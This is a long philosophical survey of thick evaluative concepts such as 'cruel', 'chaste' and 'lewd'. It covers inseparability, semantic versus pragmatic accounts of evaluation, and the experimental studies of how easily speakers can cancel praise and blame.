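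If she has stopped using the concept, she can follow its development but no longer takes part in it. If she uses it to criticise the fear of pleasure, that concern will probably begin to guide her judgments about new cases, and she and the believers may call different people chaste. So the reply shows that someone can drop the admiration and still sort the old cases, but it gives less reason to think that she would sort new ones the same way.

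### Blackburn on "cute"

Simon Blackburn objected in 1998 that Inseparability would protect bad attitudes from criticism. His example was "cute" as people apply it to adult women. He thought that men who use the word respond to an infantile, unthreatening appearance with admiration or desire, and that women who use it respond with envy and emulation. A critic wants to say that women don't deserve admiration for looking this way. To say so, she has to identify the appearance separately from the admiration, and Blackburn thought that Inseparability would prevent this.

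The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on behalf of the inseparabilist that calling a woman cute can entail a general description, namely that the judgment has to do with an infantile and unthreatening appearance, even if the concept has more descriptive content than that. Similarly, "red" entails "coloured", but "coloured" is not a full description of red. A critic of the concept can therefore say that no feature of this general kind makes admiration for an adult woman appropriate, without needing a neutral description that picks out exactly the women people call cute.

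That seems enough to make criticism possible, but the inseparabilist still has to reconcile it with an account of evaluation. If being cute is a way of being good, a critic who finds nothing good in it should deny that any woman is cute in this sense, however well she fits the description. Kirchin's account lets the critic say that some women are cute and that this is nothing to admire. The critic then keeps the concept but rejects the attitude, which is close to what Blackburn thought Inseparability couldn't allow.

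### Growth and replacement

Defenders of Inseparability can accept that people sometimes change what they call cruel without losing the concept. Putnam followed the philosopher Iris Murdoch in holding that a person can always improve their understanding of a concept like cruelty. Someone who thinks that "brave" just means "not afraid to risk life and limb" has missed the difference between bravery and rashness. When he learns the difference, he will call fewer people brave because he understands bravery better, not because he has taken up a new concept.

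The town could come to see neglect as cruel in the same way. Seeing the dog owner's indifference as cruel would already involve condemning it, so people wouldn't classify him first and then look for a reason to blame him. The town council could instead decree that "cruel" also covers keeping a dog without a licence, but nobody finds that hateful. If people still winced at the word, they would do so from the kind of habit Stevenson described, and an inseparabilist could say that the council had kept the name and replaced the concept.

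Williams's remarks on justice show how much he thought a concept could change. Modern ideas of equal rights are very different from the ideas that supported medieval hierarchies, and we no longer accept the religious and metaphysical stories that justified those hierarchies. But Williams thought that both sets of ideas were conceptions of justice in the same sense of the word. Radicals can present their egalitarian ideas as descendants of the older ones, while conservatives can look for a less egalitarian successor. Reflection has discredited the old justifications, but the concept of justice is still in use, whereas reflection has largely driven the concept of chastity out of use.

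A thick concept with no separate parts might persist because of the interest behind it. On Pryor's account, a group singles out certain characteristics for praise or blame because it already cares about how its members treat each other, and this concern explains both what the concept covers and why it matters. The blame in "cruel" would then last as long as the group's concern did, even as the word came to cover new cases.

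This brings Inseparability close to the view it opposes, since the concern now looks like a component that stays fixed while the description changes. An inseparabilist can reply that nobody can say exactly what the town is concerned about without using the concept of cruelty. But then nobody can use the concern as an independent check on whether the concept has been revised or replaced. Conceptual engineers, who study how to revise concepts deliberately, have proposed other tests for whether it is still the same concept. With Inseparability alone, the townspeople have to judge by their current outlook, which may itself have changed.

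## Whether the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning

Elstein and Hurka think the blame in "cruel" is a distinct component of the word's meaning. Defenders of Inseparability deny that it is distinct, but they also assume it is part of the meaning. Some philosophers of language doubt this and think the blame comes only from how people use the word. Whether they are right affects what happens to the blame when a word's extension changes.

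The dispute is about global evaluations, such as the praise in "courageous". Someone could deny that this praise is part of the word's meaning and still accept that the meaning includes an embedded judgment that the agent's goal was worth the risk.

Much of the evidence concerns "chaste", which people apply to a certain kind of sexual restraint. A speaker who says "Isolde is chaste" normally conveys that Isolde is good in some way for being restrained. There are five main accounts of how the speaker conveys this.

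### Five ways to convey praise

"Jack is a bachelor" is false if Jack has a wife, because being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor". On the *semantic view*, being good in some way is likewise part of the meaning of "chaste", so "Isolde is chaste" is false if she is not good in that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the most widely accepted view.

Sentences also convey what speakers take for granted. A man who says "I don't regret joining the Communist party" *presupposes* that he joined it. Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic argued in 2016 that thick words convey evaluations as presuppositions. In *The semantics and pragmatics of slurs and thick terms* (2017), Cepollaro takes "lewd" to mean sexually explicit beyond conventional boundaries, and to trigger the presupposition that things are bad for crossing those boundaries. "Chaste" would describe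 restraint and presuppose that restraint is good.

"Shaq is tall but agile" is true in the same circumstances as "Shaq is tall and agile", yet "but" suggests that his agility is surprising in a tall man. Anyone who misses this doesn't fully understand "but", so the suggestion comes from the word's conventional meaning. The sentence can still be true if the suggestion is false. Philosophers call this kind of suggestion a *conventional implicature*. If the praise in "chaste" is a conventional implicature, "Isolde is chaste" can be true even if there is nothing good about her restraint.

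A *conversational implicature* depends on the hearer's reasoning instead. If a friend asks whether you are coming to Jack's party and you answer "I have to work", she will conclude that you aren't coming. You haven't said so, but she assumes you meant to answer her question. Blackburn sometimes suggests that thick words convey praise and blame in this way.

The last account, the *Not-At-Issue View*, comes from Väyrynen in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013). Someone who says "Isolde is chaste" is mainly classifying her, and the idea that chastity is good stays in the background. Hearers pick it up because everyone knows that people who use the word mostly approve of chastity and hardly ever use it neutrally. On this view, approval is no more part of the meaning of "chaste" than it is of "athletic" or "chocolatey", which people also use as compliments. If someone objects to the approval,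 it becomes the topic of conversation.

### Denying the praise outright

Kyle (2013) begins the case for the semantic view in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* by noting how odd it is to say "Nancy is generous, and she's not good in any way". Either half would be fine alone, but together they sound almost as bad as "Jack is a bachelor, and he's not unmarried". Kyle thinks both sentences sound bad because the second half contradicts the first.

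The evaluation that a thick word conveys seems hard to cancel, which counts heavily against treating it as a conversational implicature. People can cancel conversational implicatures without any oddity, as in "Some students attended; in fact, all of them did" or "I have to work, but I don't mean that I'll miss the party". By contrast, "Isolde is chaste, but by that I'm not saying that she's better in any way" sounds bad, and experiments with ordinary speakers have so far supported this judgment.

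This test does not rule out presupposition or conventional implicature, because it is also odd to say that Shaq is tall but agile and that his agility is just what you would expect. Kyle therefore needs further arguments against them. He observes that "Nancy is generous, and she's good in a way" sounds redundant, whereas people can state many conventional implicatures without redundancy, as in "Even Bill passed the test, and he was among the least likely".

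To argue that the evaluation isn't presupposed, he imagines that Bob, who admires Nancy for being careful with money, says that she isn't generous, though she isn't selfish either. Bob says nothing that presupposes generosity is good. If Sue replies that Nancy *is* generous and isn't good in any way, her reply is still odd, so a shared assumption in favour of generosity can't explain the oddness.

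Kyle has to allow that Ebenezer Scrooge, who despises generosity, could make sense in calling Nancy generous and not good in any way. He answers that what counts as "good in a way" depends on context. Among people who despise thieves, "She's not good in any way" can be true of a highly skilled thief, because nobody there counts skill at theft as a way of being good. Similarly, where everyone knows that Scrooge despises generosity, its merits don't count, so he doesn't contradict himself. This defends the semantic view against the example, but it also makes the praise depend partly on what the people in the conversation value, which is close to Väyrynen's view.

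### Why people avoid the word altogether

When a lawyer asked Oscar Wilde in court whether he thought a story was blasphemous, Wilde replied that "blasphemous" was not a word of his. If condemnation is part of what "blasphemous" means, and Wilde thought no story deserves condemnation for irreverence, he could simply have answered no.

People who see nothing good in chastity behave like Wilde. They naturally don't say "Isolde is chaste", but they are also reluctant to say any of these:

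- Isolde isn't chaste.
- Is Isolde chaste?
- Isolde might be chaste.
- If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan.

Someone who uses one of these sentences doesn't say that Isolde is chaste. On the semantic view, they therefore don't say that she is good, and it is unclear what there is to object to. But presuppositions survive in such sentences. "He regrets joining the Communist party" and "He doesn't regret joining the Communist party" both presuppose that he joined. Conventional implicatures also survive, as does background information of the kind Väyrynen describes. Conversational implicatures mostly disappear. For example, "I don't have to work" gives your friend no reason to think you'll miss the party. The reluctance therefore favours presupposition, conventional implicature and the Not-At-Issue View.

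Kyle replies that the objectors are avoiding a different implication in each case. "Smith isn't happy" usually suggests that Smith is unhappy, and "Isolde isn't chaste" usually suggests that she is unchaste. An objector rejects the whole scale that runs from chaste to unchaste, so she doesn't want to place Isolde at the bottom of it. Kyle thinks Wilde may have been avoiding the suggestion that the story was somewhat reverent. The sentence with "if" suggests that Isolde may well be chaste, which an objector doesn't believe of anyone. Kyle adds that the evidence from conditionals is weaker, since an objector might willingly say such things while playing devil's advocate with a pious friend.

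Felka and Franzén, in *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents*, prefer a single explanation, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. Someone who thinks that nobody is good for being sexually restrained could say "Nobody is chaste", which is more informative than "Isolde isn't chaste". Mentioning only Isolde suggests that other people are chaste. But if this explanation is right, objectors should be comfortable saying "Nobody is chaste", and that sounds like a complaint about declining morals. Felka and Franzén could use Kyle's explanation here and say that the sentence suggests everyone is unchaste, but then they would have two explanations again.

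Eklund (2014), in *Thickness and Evaluation*, a review of Väyrynen's book, gives a more troubling reply. He imagines an "antimoralist" who thinks that the notion of goodness belongs to a defective ideology and that people should replace it. She would refuse to say that giving to charity is good, that it isn't good, or that it might be good. If such reluctance shows that praise isn't part of the meaning of "chaste", it should also show that praise isn't part of the meaning of "good", which few people would accept. Eklund finds it natural to say that "good" conveys two evaluations. One is part of its meaning, and the other is the speaker's approval of evaluating things in that way, which is what the antimoralist objects to. If "good" works like this, "chaste" may work the same way.

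Väyrynen could say that the antimoralist is merely confused, and that she should keep the word "good" and argue that people are wrong about which things are good. Eklund admits that this is intuitive but wants an argument for it.

### Setting the praise aside

People can't comfortably deny the praise right after calling Isolde chaste, but they can set it aside less directly. An objector can say "Whether or not Isolde is chaste, she is in no way better for her sexual restraint". Someone undecided about the value of chastity can say that, whether or not it is a good thing, Isolde "can be truthfully and neutrally described as being chaste". In Blackburn's example, a reveller complains that last year's carnival "wasn't lewd enough". Eklund removed "enough", in case that word was responsible for the effect, and had the reveller say that the carnival was fun but simply wasn't lewd. In a later version,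 the reveller hopes the carnival will be lewd next year.

If calling something "lewd" means calling it bad, the reveller is hoping for a carnival that is bad in some way. That isn't absurd, because people also hope for desserts they know are bad for them. Eklund makes a related point about Satan's line "Evil, be thou my good" in *Paradise Lost*. Nobody concludes from it that "evil" isn't evaluative. So the carnival sentence is rather weak evidence. The sentences about Isolde are stronger evidence, because their speakers deny or suspend the judgment that restraint is good, rather than merely express an unusual preference.

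These sentences fit the Not-At-Issue View well, since speakers can set aside an assumption that is only normally in the background. They count against conventional implicature, because speakers can't suspend the contrast in "but" this way. For example, "Whether or not agility is surprising in a tall man, Shaq is tall but agile" sounds wrong. A presupposition is easier to suspend if it comes from the speaker's beliefs about what everyone in the conversation accepts than if the word carries it by convention.

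Defenders of the semantic view can say that the speakers are using "chaste" in a non-literal sense, or that the sentences are worse than they sound. Eklund proposes a third option, based on an old theory of names. Suppose the name "Homer" gets its meaning from three descriptions people associate with it, that he was a poet who wrote the *Iliad*, that he wrote the *Odyssey* and that he was blind. If the name refers to whoever fits most of these descriptions, it can refer to a man who could see. Someone can then say "Homer wasn't blind" without misusing the name. Praise could be part of the meaning of "chaste" in a similar way, so that a competent speaker could still reject it. Eklund doesn't accept this theory of names, but he thinks that a principle can help give a word its meaning and still be false.

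### Trouble for the accounts in the middle

Treating the evaluation as a presupposition or a conventional implicature seems an attractive compromise, because it makes the evaluation part of the word's meaning but not part of what the speaker asserts. Both proposals face further difficulties.

A speaker who doesn't want to suggest a contrast can replace "but" with "and". Hare thought a neutral word could likewise replace a thick word, but often nobody can produce even a rough paraphrase. Felka and Franzén consider this a serious problem for the conventional implicature account. They think the account works better for slurs, since anyone who rejects a slur for Germans can say "German" instead.

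Presuppositions don't need neutral substitutes. But speakers can normally put a presupposition into an "if" clause, as in "If Henry came to the dinner, he went to the grocery store before". Felka and Franzén point out that "If sexually overt behaviour is bad in some way, then Mick is lewd" sounds wrong. Cepollaro and Stojanovic had replied that pronouns such as "she" presuppose that someone is female, and that "If John is female, she is popular amongst boys" sounds wrong too. Felka and Franzén attribute this to the name "John", because the sentence sounds better with a name that either sex can have, such as "Carmen".

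Väyrynen has another objection. If you tell a stranger that you don't regret joining the party, the stranger will normally accept that you joined it. But people who reject the morality behind "chaste" won't accept that restraint is good just because somebody has used the word. Speakers often know this in advance, yet they can still sensibly call Isolde chaste.

The linguist Oswald Ducrot provided a further test with the French verb for "find". In English, "I find the Norwegian teacher nice" sounds natural, but "I find the nice teacher Norwegian" does not. Both sentences convey that the teacher is nice, but only the first makes this its main claim. So "find" seems to require an evaluation in the main claim, not just in a presupposition. "I find Mick lewd" and "I find him generous" also sound natural, so Felka and Franzén conclude that the evaluation in these words is neither presupposed nor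 conventionally implicated.

Some people accept "I find him tall", although "tall" seems purely descriptive. Felka and Franzén answer that the sentence works only if the speaker means something like "too tall", since "I find him taller than Mr. Bergman" is clearly odd. A more serious worry is that "I find it courageous" may sound natural because judging courage requires judging whether a goal was worth the danger. The test would then be detecting that embedded evaluation, which would leave open whether the praise is part of the word's meaning. Felka and Franzén don't try to decide between the semantic view and a purely pragmatic one like Väyrynen's.

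### Is nobody chaste?

Suppose the objectors are right and nobody is good in any way for being sexually restrained. On the semantic view, it is then false to call Isolde or anyone else chaste, so "chaste" is *empty*, like "witch". On the other accounts, the word can still be true of Isolde, but people who use it also give her credit she doesn't deserve. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's term, the word "misevaluates".

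Eklund finds it hard to believe that objectionable thick words are true of nothing. People who reject prudish views about sex can still easily think of behaviour that is obviously lewd. He also argues that if this were the only problem with an objectionable word, objectors could use it freely as long as they never applied it to anyone. Kyle's explanation of their reluctance is meant to answer this second argument, but it doesn't make the claim that nothing is lewd and nobody is chaste any easier to believe.

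Cepollaro's account avoids emptiness but has to explain what happens when a presupposition is false. "The current king of France is bald" leaves hearers wondering whom the speaker means, and many philosophers think it is neither true nor false. Felka and Franzén object that "Mick is lewd" isn't defective in this way, even if there is nothing wrong with overt sexuality. Cepollaro answers that some false presuppositions have little effect on the rest of what is said. If Lucy says to Mary, "So your wife is Italian", Mary can reply that her partner is Italian but they are only engaged, which corrects the presupposition and accepts the rest. An objector could similarly accept that Isolde is restrained and reject the praise.

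Lucy is easier to correct than an admirer of chastity, however, because she has no reason to doubt what Mary says about her own engagement. Cepollaro leaves it to ethics to determine when an evaluation is correct. The semantic view also depends on ethics, since facts about language cannot settle whether restraint is good and therefore whether anyone is chaste.

### When the word covers new people

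Suppose a congregation that has always reserved "chaste" for people who abstain from sex altogether redefines the word to include faithful married couples. Whether calling these couples chaste also praises them depends on whether the evaluation is part of the word's meaning.

On the semantic view it does so automatically, at least in what people say, because they can't literally call the couples chaste without calling them good in some way. But the word's meaning doesn't make the couples good. If neither abstinence nor fidelity is good in any way, the word applied to nobody before the change and still applies to nobody. If fidelity is good and abstinence isn't, the word applied to nobody until the congregation changed its meaning, and now it applies to people who are faithful.

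If the praise is a conventional implicature, it also follows automatically, but it does not affect the word's extension. The couples are chaste if they fit the new description, and calling them "chaste" praises them by linguistic convention, just as "but" signals a contrast between whatever it joins. This account is the closest to Stevenson's story about "culture", in which a word keeps its praise whether or not the people it newly applies to deserve it.

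If the praise is presupposed, speakers now take for granted that fidelity is good. This causes no trouble among members who agree, but an outsider who sees no merit in fidelity will resist it. Philosophers disagree about what such speakers presuppose. One view is that they presuppose that fidelity is good, which could be false even if the congregation sincerely believes it. Another is that they presuppose only that the speaker *believes* fidelity is good, which is true of any sincere member. Cepollaro prefers the first view.

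A conversational implicature would be the least reliable. Hearers would have to work out each time whether the speaker admired the couples, and their experience with the old cases might not help.

On the Not-At-Issue View, "chaste" conveys praise as long as everybody knows that people who use the word generally approve. If the members admire the couples as much as they admired the abstainers, hearers will keep expecting approval. But if the church office starts writing "chaste" on its forms for anyone without a recorded affair, hearers might stop expecting approval after enough years, and the word would lose its praise without anyone having decided to remove it.

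The members might still rely on what they admire in chastity when they decide whether the couples count as chaste. *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* argues that the non-evaluative part of a thick word's meaning can leave open what the word applies to, whether or not the evaluation is also part of the meaning. So if people need their values to extend "chaste" to new cases, that alone doesn't favour the semantic view.

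In Eklund's thought experiment, a community that used "good" to praise very different things from the ones we praise would still mean *good* by it, but a community that used "athletic" to praise people who never exercise would not mean *athletic*. Eklund thinks "lewd" falls between the two, so that a large, stable change either in what people apply it to or in how they evaluate those things would change its meaning. He admits that this is speculative. If he is right, a drastic enough redefinition would change the meaning of the congregation's word even though they still used it as praise.

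### Words and concepts

Väyrynen concludes from his account of thick words that if evaluation isn't essential to thinking with thick concepts, philosophers have greatly exaggerated the importance of those concepts for ethics. Eklund objects that the linguistic evidence concerns what words mean, and that people may have concepts that aren't the meaning of any of their words. "Chaste" might mean only a kind of restraint, while believers use it to convey a richer thought in which restraint and its goodness can't be separated. But he acknowledges that if these concepts are as central to ethics as their defenders think, it is strange that no words express them. Cepollaro takes no position on concepts.

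Eklund also distinguishes using a word from having the outlook behind it. Someone who overhears a conversation about Bob can ask who Bob is, and refer to him, without having met him. Similarly, people who don't share the outlook behind "lewd" might use the word correctly only because others in their community have that outlook, or once had it.

This makes it risky to infer from a word's history that a concept has survived. Suppose the townspeople's grandchildren apply "cruel" to exactly the acts their grandparents did but no longer condemn any of them. If Väyrynen is right about the word, its meaning could be unchanged. The grandchildren might still lack their grandparents' concept, because the grandparents may have used the word to convey a thought that nobody could have without condemning the act.

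## Experiments on separating evaluation from description

Philosophers who disagree about whether "cruel" means something bad have mostly relied on their own sense of which sentences sound contradictory. Since 2020, Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter of the University of Zurich, often with other researchers, have tested such sentences on hundreds of ordinary English speakers. They found that the blame a word conveys is about as hard to take back as part of the word's meaning. Praise is easier to take back, which none of the theories had predicted. These experiments measure how closely an evaluation is tied to a word at one time, and there is less evidence about what happens to the evaluation when the word's descriptive content changes.

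### Taking back what a word conveys

The experiments mainly use Grice's cancellability test, in which a speaker conveys something and then denies having meant it, and listeners judge whether she has contradicted herself. She can take back a conversational implicature without contradicting herself, but not what her words entail. Particularised implicatures depend on the occasion, as when "There is the door" hints that somebody should leave. People draw generalised implicatures on almost any occasion. For example, if a speaker says that she ate some of the cookies, people usually conclude that she left a few.

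Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, trained 868 people to recognise contradictions and analysed the answers of the 779 who got at least one of two practice questions right. Each person read sentences of only one of seven kinds. In four of these, the speaker used a thick word for somebody's behaviour or character and then took back the evaluation, for example by calling Amy rude and adding, "but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". The other three kinds were for comparison. The negative thick words were "cowardly", "cruel", "manipulative", "rude", "selfish" and "vicious", and the positive ones were "compassionate", "courageous", "friendly", "generous", "honest" and "virtuous". People rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 for "definitely not" to 9 for "definitely yes".

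| What the speaker took back | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Blame for behaviour | 7.29 |
| Blame for character | 7.21 |
| Praise for behaviour | 5.98 |
| Praise for character | 6.22 |
| A semantic entailment, such as that a couch is furniture | 7.33 |
| A generalised implicature, such as that she left some cookies | 3.04 |
| A particularised implicature, such as that somebody should leave | 2.70 |

This is strong evidence that the evaluation in these words isn't an ordinary conversational implicature. The results fit the semantic view better, though not perfectly. With positive and negative words pooled, the averages were 6.64 for behaviour and 6.72 for character, both slightly but significantly below the 7.33 for entailments. The negative words alone didn't differ significantly from the entailments.

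The researchers' choice of entailments also affects how close thick words come to entailment. People gave 8.14 to a speaker who called a woman a widow but denied saying that her spouse had died, and only 6.10 to one who called something a lake but denied saying that it consisted of water. Nine of the twelve thick words scored higher than the lake example when applied to behaviour.

The test can't distinguish between the remaining theories, since presuppositions and conventional implicatures are also hard to cancel, and Willemsen and Reuter point out that Inseparability fits the high ratings too. Cepollaro, replying to Willemsen's *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, added that either side can explain away unfavorable ratings. A defender of the semantic view can say that people sometimes read a thick word non-literally to make sense of an odd sentence. A defender of a pragmatic view can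 say that the blame is cancellable in principle but so familiar that people struggle to ignore it.

Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about Väyrynen's Not-At-Issue View in particular. First, Willemsen and Reuter left out words connected with religion and sexual morality because many people reject the evaluations those words convey. That was sensible for a first study, but it excluded "chaste" and "lewd", the words over which the theories disagree most. Second, as Väyrynen objects, the speakers tried only direct cancellation. Participants rated no sentence that sets the praise aside indirectly, as "whether or not chastity is a good thing" does.

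### Why praise is easier to take back

The gap between praise and blame appeared in every pair of opposites. For behaviour, "cruel" scored 8.05 and "honest" 5.12. Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found that the gap persists in other forms of sentence, such as the general claim "People are rude", and that it also appears between "good" and "bad". Hardly anyone thinks that praise lies outside the meaning of "good", so the lower ratings for "honest" aren't good evidence that praise lies outside the meaning of "honest".

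Willemsen and Reuter had first noticed the gap in a smaller experiment with 205 people, where negative words averaged 7.17 and positive ones 5.81. In *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020), they tested three explanations for it. When 399 other people rated how good or bad the behaviour was, or how positive or negative it was to say so, the positive words came out stronger. This counts against the explanation that the positive words they had chosen were weaker.

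Perhaps exceptions come to mind more easily for virtues. People can be too honest, or courageous in a bad cause, but it's hard to imagine somebody being so cruel that it becomes a good thing. To test this, the researchers asked 212 people how natural it sounds to call an act "courageous, but good" or "rude, but bad", hoping these sentences wouldn't bring exceptions to mind. The positive versions still sounded more natural, at 3.81 against 2.71 on a 9-point scale. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because "courageous, but good" makes most sense to a listener who is already thinking of courage that isn't good. By 2021, Willemsen and Reuter were calling the appeal to exceptions "very powerful". People had taken slightly longer over the positive words, perhaps because they were thinking of exceptions. But the gap also appeared for character, which is harder to explain this way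 because honesty as a trait does more good than harm.

The third explanation is that people may hold speakers to their criticisms more strictly than to their compliments, because an unintended criticism can damage somebody's reputation. In line with this, 190 people agreed more strongly that a speaker who doesn't mean to evaluate should have avoided the word when it was negative (6.9) than when it was positive (5.8).

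Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, proposed a fourth explanation. On this account, people expect a certain amount of decency from each other, and someone who shows only that much has done well but earns no praise. Returning a greeting, for example, is friendly but impresses nobody. "Friendly" can therefore be used merely to report adequate behaviour. "Rude" has no such use, because there is no amount of rudeness that people owe each other.

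In their first experiment, 700 people each read one sentence in which the speaker added that she meant the word in a fully neutral way. The researchers included this to check that people weren't just imagining "honest" as a criticism. Negative thick words scored well above the middle of the scale. Positive ones averaged 4.90, but few people chose a number near that average. The most common answers were 1 and 9, which the researchers took as a sign that positive words have two uses. Answers for negative words did not split this way, although they should have if the cause were instead that some people are stricter about contradictions than others.

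A second experiment, with 340 people, confirmed that behaviour described by negative words is further from what people expect than behaviour described by positive words, by an average of 1.66 points against 0.91. In the third, 505 people read short stories, such as one in which an office worker called Andrew returns a colleague's "Good morning". In another version, he also smiles and wishes the colleague luck with a presentation. An onlooker then calls what he did friendly. People heard much more praise in the word when Andrew had done more than expected, and the odds of their calling its use neutral were about 4.6 times higher when he had done only the minimum. But Andrew is also friendlier when he wishes his colleague luck, and the researchers admit that they can't separate the effect of expectations from the effect of how kind he was.

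If they are right, a word can become weaker praise without any change in what it describes, because good behaviour has become normal. Suppose a town starts to count returning a lost wallet as generous. Calling a man generous for it will praise him only if people didn't already expect him to return it. Blame should carry over to new cases more dependably, though perhaps not everywhere. In a town where everyone leaves dogs chained up without water, people expect this neglect, and calling it cruel may sound milder than it does elsewhere.

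### A study that found no gap

Colombo and Cassani (2026), in *Thickness is more than affective valence*, found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick words. They studied English, Dutch and Italian, combining the cancellability test with a fill-in-the-blank task, word-association networks and pleasantness ratings. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) had reported that a word's pleasantness, together with the words that usually appear near it, predicts how easily people can cancel its evaluation. Colombo and Cassani therefore compared thick words with descriptive words that were equally pleasant or unpleasant. The two groups still behaved differently, which suggests that calling somebody courageous does more than describe them with a pleasant word.

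Colombo and Cassani's result about positive and negative words may conflict with the Zurich experiments, but both could be right. Colombo and Cassani included words like "smart" and "tasty" as well as moral ones. If the gap between positive and negative words comes from what people expect of each other morally, there is no reason to expect it for "tasty", and including such words could hide a gap among the moral ones. But Colombo and Cassani found no reliable difference between moral, epistemic and aesthetic words, which makes this explanation less convincing.

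Language could also affect the results. The Zurich group tested only English speakers, and Willemsen and colleagues had warned that cultures might differ over when a speaker may withdraw a criticism. The task could matter too, since a gap in judgments about contradiction needn't appear when people fill in blanks or associate words. Matching words for pleasantness may even have removed the gap. If taking back any unpleasant remark sounds odd, even a purely descriptive one, then comparing negative thick words with equally unpleasant descriptive words would cancel out that oddness.

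It would help to run the Zurich sentences, with the same twelve moral words, in Dutch and Italian. For now, the gap is well supported for moral words in English, where several experiments by overlapping teams have found it, but it would be risky to base a general theory of thick concepts on it.

### "Truly courageous" and "a true scientist"

Researchers can also look for evaluation in the words people combine. A standard sentiment dictionary gives "sunny" and "honest" the same positive score, though only "honest" expresses approval of somebody. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) predicted that "truly" would distinguish such pairs, because people use it to stress an evaluation. They counted how often it came before each of 45 adjectives in a large collection of American English. "Truly" preceded 2.74 of every thousand uses of "courageous"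 and 0.17 of every thousand uses of "sunny". The average rate per thousand was 1.11 for moral thick words, 0.14 for pleasant or unpleasant words that don't evaluate, and 0.05 for neutral words such as "wooden".

"Really" showed a similar but less clear pattern, partly because Americans often say "really loud". "Very" didn't separate the groups, so the effect isn't due to emphasis alone. A score combining "truly" and "really" sorted evaluative words from the others with 90.7% accuracy, after the researchers removed two extreme cases. Negative words scored somewhat higher than positive ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

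The score misclassified four words, including "cruel", even though "cruel" was the word whose blame people found hardest to take back. The two methods must be measuring different things. Perhaps the score measures how often speakers want to stress an evaluation, while the other method measures how hard the evaluation is to avoid.

Reuter and his colleagues got the idea from research on *dual character concepts*, which Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman described in 2013. These concepts have one descriptive criterion and one based on values, and someone can meet one without meeting the other. "Scientist" and "artist" are both examples. A scientist in the descriptive sense does scientific work for a living, while a scientist in the value-based sense is devoted to finding things out from evidence. A laboratory employee who adjusts her results to please her boss is a scientist only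 in the descriptive sense, and an amateur who patiently tests his ideas may be one only in the value-based sense. Reuter and colleagues give the example of Andre, a philosopher who spends all his spare time fixing things and whom people might call a "true" mechanic.

Thick concepts don't divide the way dual character concepts do. Nobody can call a woman courageous just as a compliment if she has never been willing to take a risk. The value-based side of a dual character concept also differs somewhat from praise or blame, and researchers usually call it "normative" instead of "evaluative". Reuter (2019) discusses how the two kinds of concept are related.

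In a dual character concept, the second criterion could carry a value over to a new list of descriptive features. The daily work of scientists has changed enormously since 1700, but people can still ask whether someone who does the new work cares about evidence. "Cruel" has no second criterion of this kind, so a campaigner who says that neglect is "truly cruel" still has to show that neglect fits the description. In Stevenson's example, the man who said that imaginative sensitivity was "true" culture was proposing a new criterion, although he presented it as an old one.

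### Criticism without advice

Williams thought that thick concepts both evaluate and guide action. Willemsen and Martens tested whether ordinary speakers agree in *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?* In their first experiment, 400 people read about Sally, who lists points for and against her options and writes that one "would be cruel", or "honest", or "ordinary". People rated how much this would count for or against the option, from −4 to 4. Negative thick words averaged −2.43, positive ones 2.39 and descriptive ones 1.11. Another 402 people gave similar answers when a friend made the remark to Sally instead.

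In a third experiment, 601 people judged whether speakers contradicted themselves in cases such as calling what Robin did cruel, then adding that they weren't saying Robin should have acted differently. Most people saw no contradiction. Contradiction ratings averaged 3.63 for negative thick words and 2.36 for positive ones, compared with 3.66 for generalised implicatures and 8.01 for entailments. So speakers seem able to withdraw the claim about how someone should have acted much more easily than the blame.

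The result is less damaging to Williams than it looks, because he allowed that other reasons can outweigh an act's brutality. Someone can consistently say that telling a patient the whole truth was cruel, that the cruelty was a reason against doing it, and that the doctor should have done it anyway. The speaker in the experiment denied that Robin should have acted differently, but didn't deny that there was a reason to. Willemsen and Martens suggest that people may have imagined stronger reasons for what Robin did. Advice was harder to take back after thin words such as "wrong", which fits this explanation because people may hear those words as judging the whole act.

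### A word that turned into a criticism

The studies described so far look at how people use words now or used them in the recent past. Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024), in *Wrongful discrimination*, studied change over time by searching two centuries of American writing for the adjectives that came before "discrimination". In the early nineteenth century, the most frequent included "nice", "just" and "careful". An 1846 review, for example, praised a writer for summing up a preacher's qualities with "nice discrimination". From the 1860s, "unjust" and "unfair" took over. By the 1930s these had declined too, and people wrote mostly about particular kinds of discrimination, above all "racial discrimination". The researchers think that critics once had to add "unjust" because the noun was neutral, and stopped when the noun itself expressed condemnation.

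That is plausible, but people may also have written "racial" more often because they were writing more about race. The word's description was also changing along with its evaluation. The reviewer in 1846 was praising an ability to notice fine differences, which is different from treating some groups worse than others.

The researchers then tested what the word means now. In an experiment with 1,256 people, the claim that a policy or a person's behaviour was discriminatory "but it is not morally wrong" scored 6.00 for contradiction, while the same claim with "selective" in place of "discriminatory" scored 2.46. In an earlier experiment with 1,019 people, the "discriminatory" claim about behaviour scored 5.05, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Their conclusion that the descriptive use is "a thing of the past" therefore seems too strong.

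The larger experiment also showed that blame needn't be *moral* blame. For "unfair", "disrespectful" and "offensive", people gave an average rating of 3.81 when the speaker denied moral wrongness, but 6.94 when she denied saying anything negative. They apparently thought a remark could be offensive without being immoral. So if the townspeople kept calling neglect cruel, they might go on criticising it after they had stopped thinking it wrong.

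The word "discrimination" began to express blame, whereas the town wants "cruel" to keep expressing blame while its descriptive content changes. Words for harm that have come to apply to more cases are a closer match, and a later section discusses them.

### How an experiment could test revision

Researchers could invent a word and try to change its description themselves. Suppose volunteers learn that the people of an island use "drelling" for hurting animals for fun, and despise anyone who does it. They practise sorting cases and hear the islanders use the word with contempt, until the volunteers do the same. Some volunteers then learn that the islanders have widened the word to include leaving an animal without water, and others that it now includes keeping a dog without a licence. Half of each group reads about an owner whom the islanders accuse of drelling, and the other half reads about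 the same owner without the word. If the first half condemns the owner more, the word caused the extra blame.

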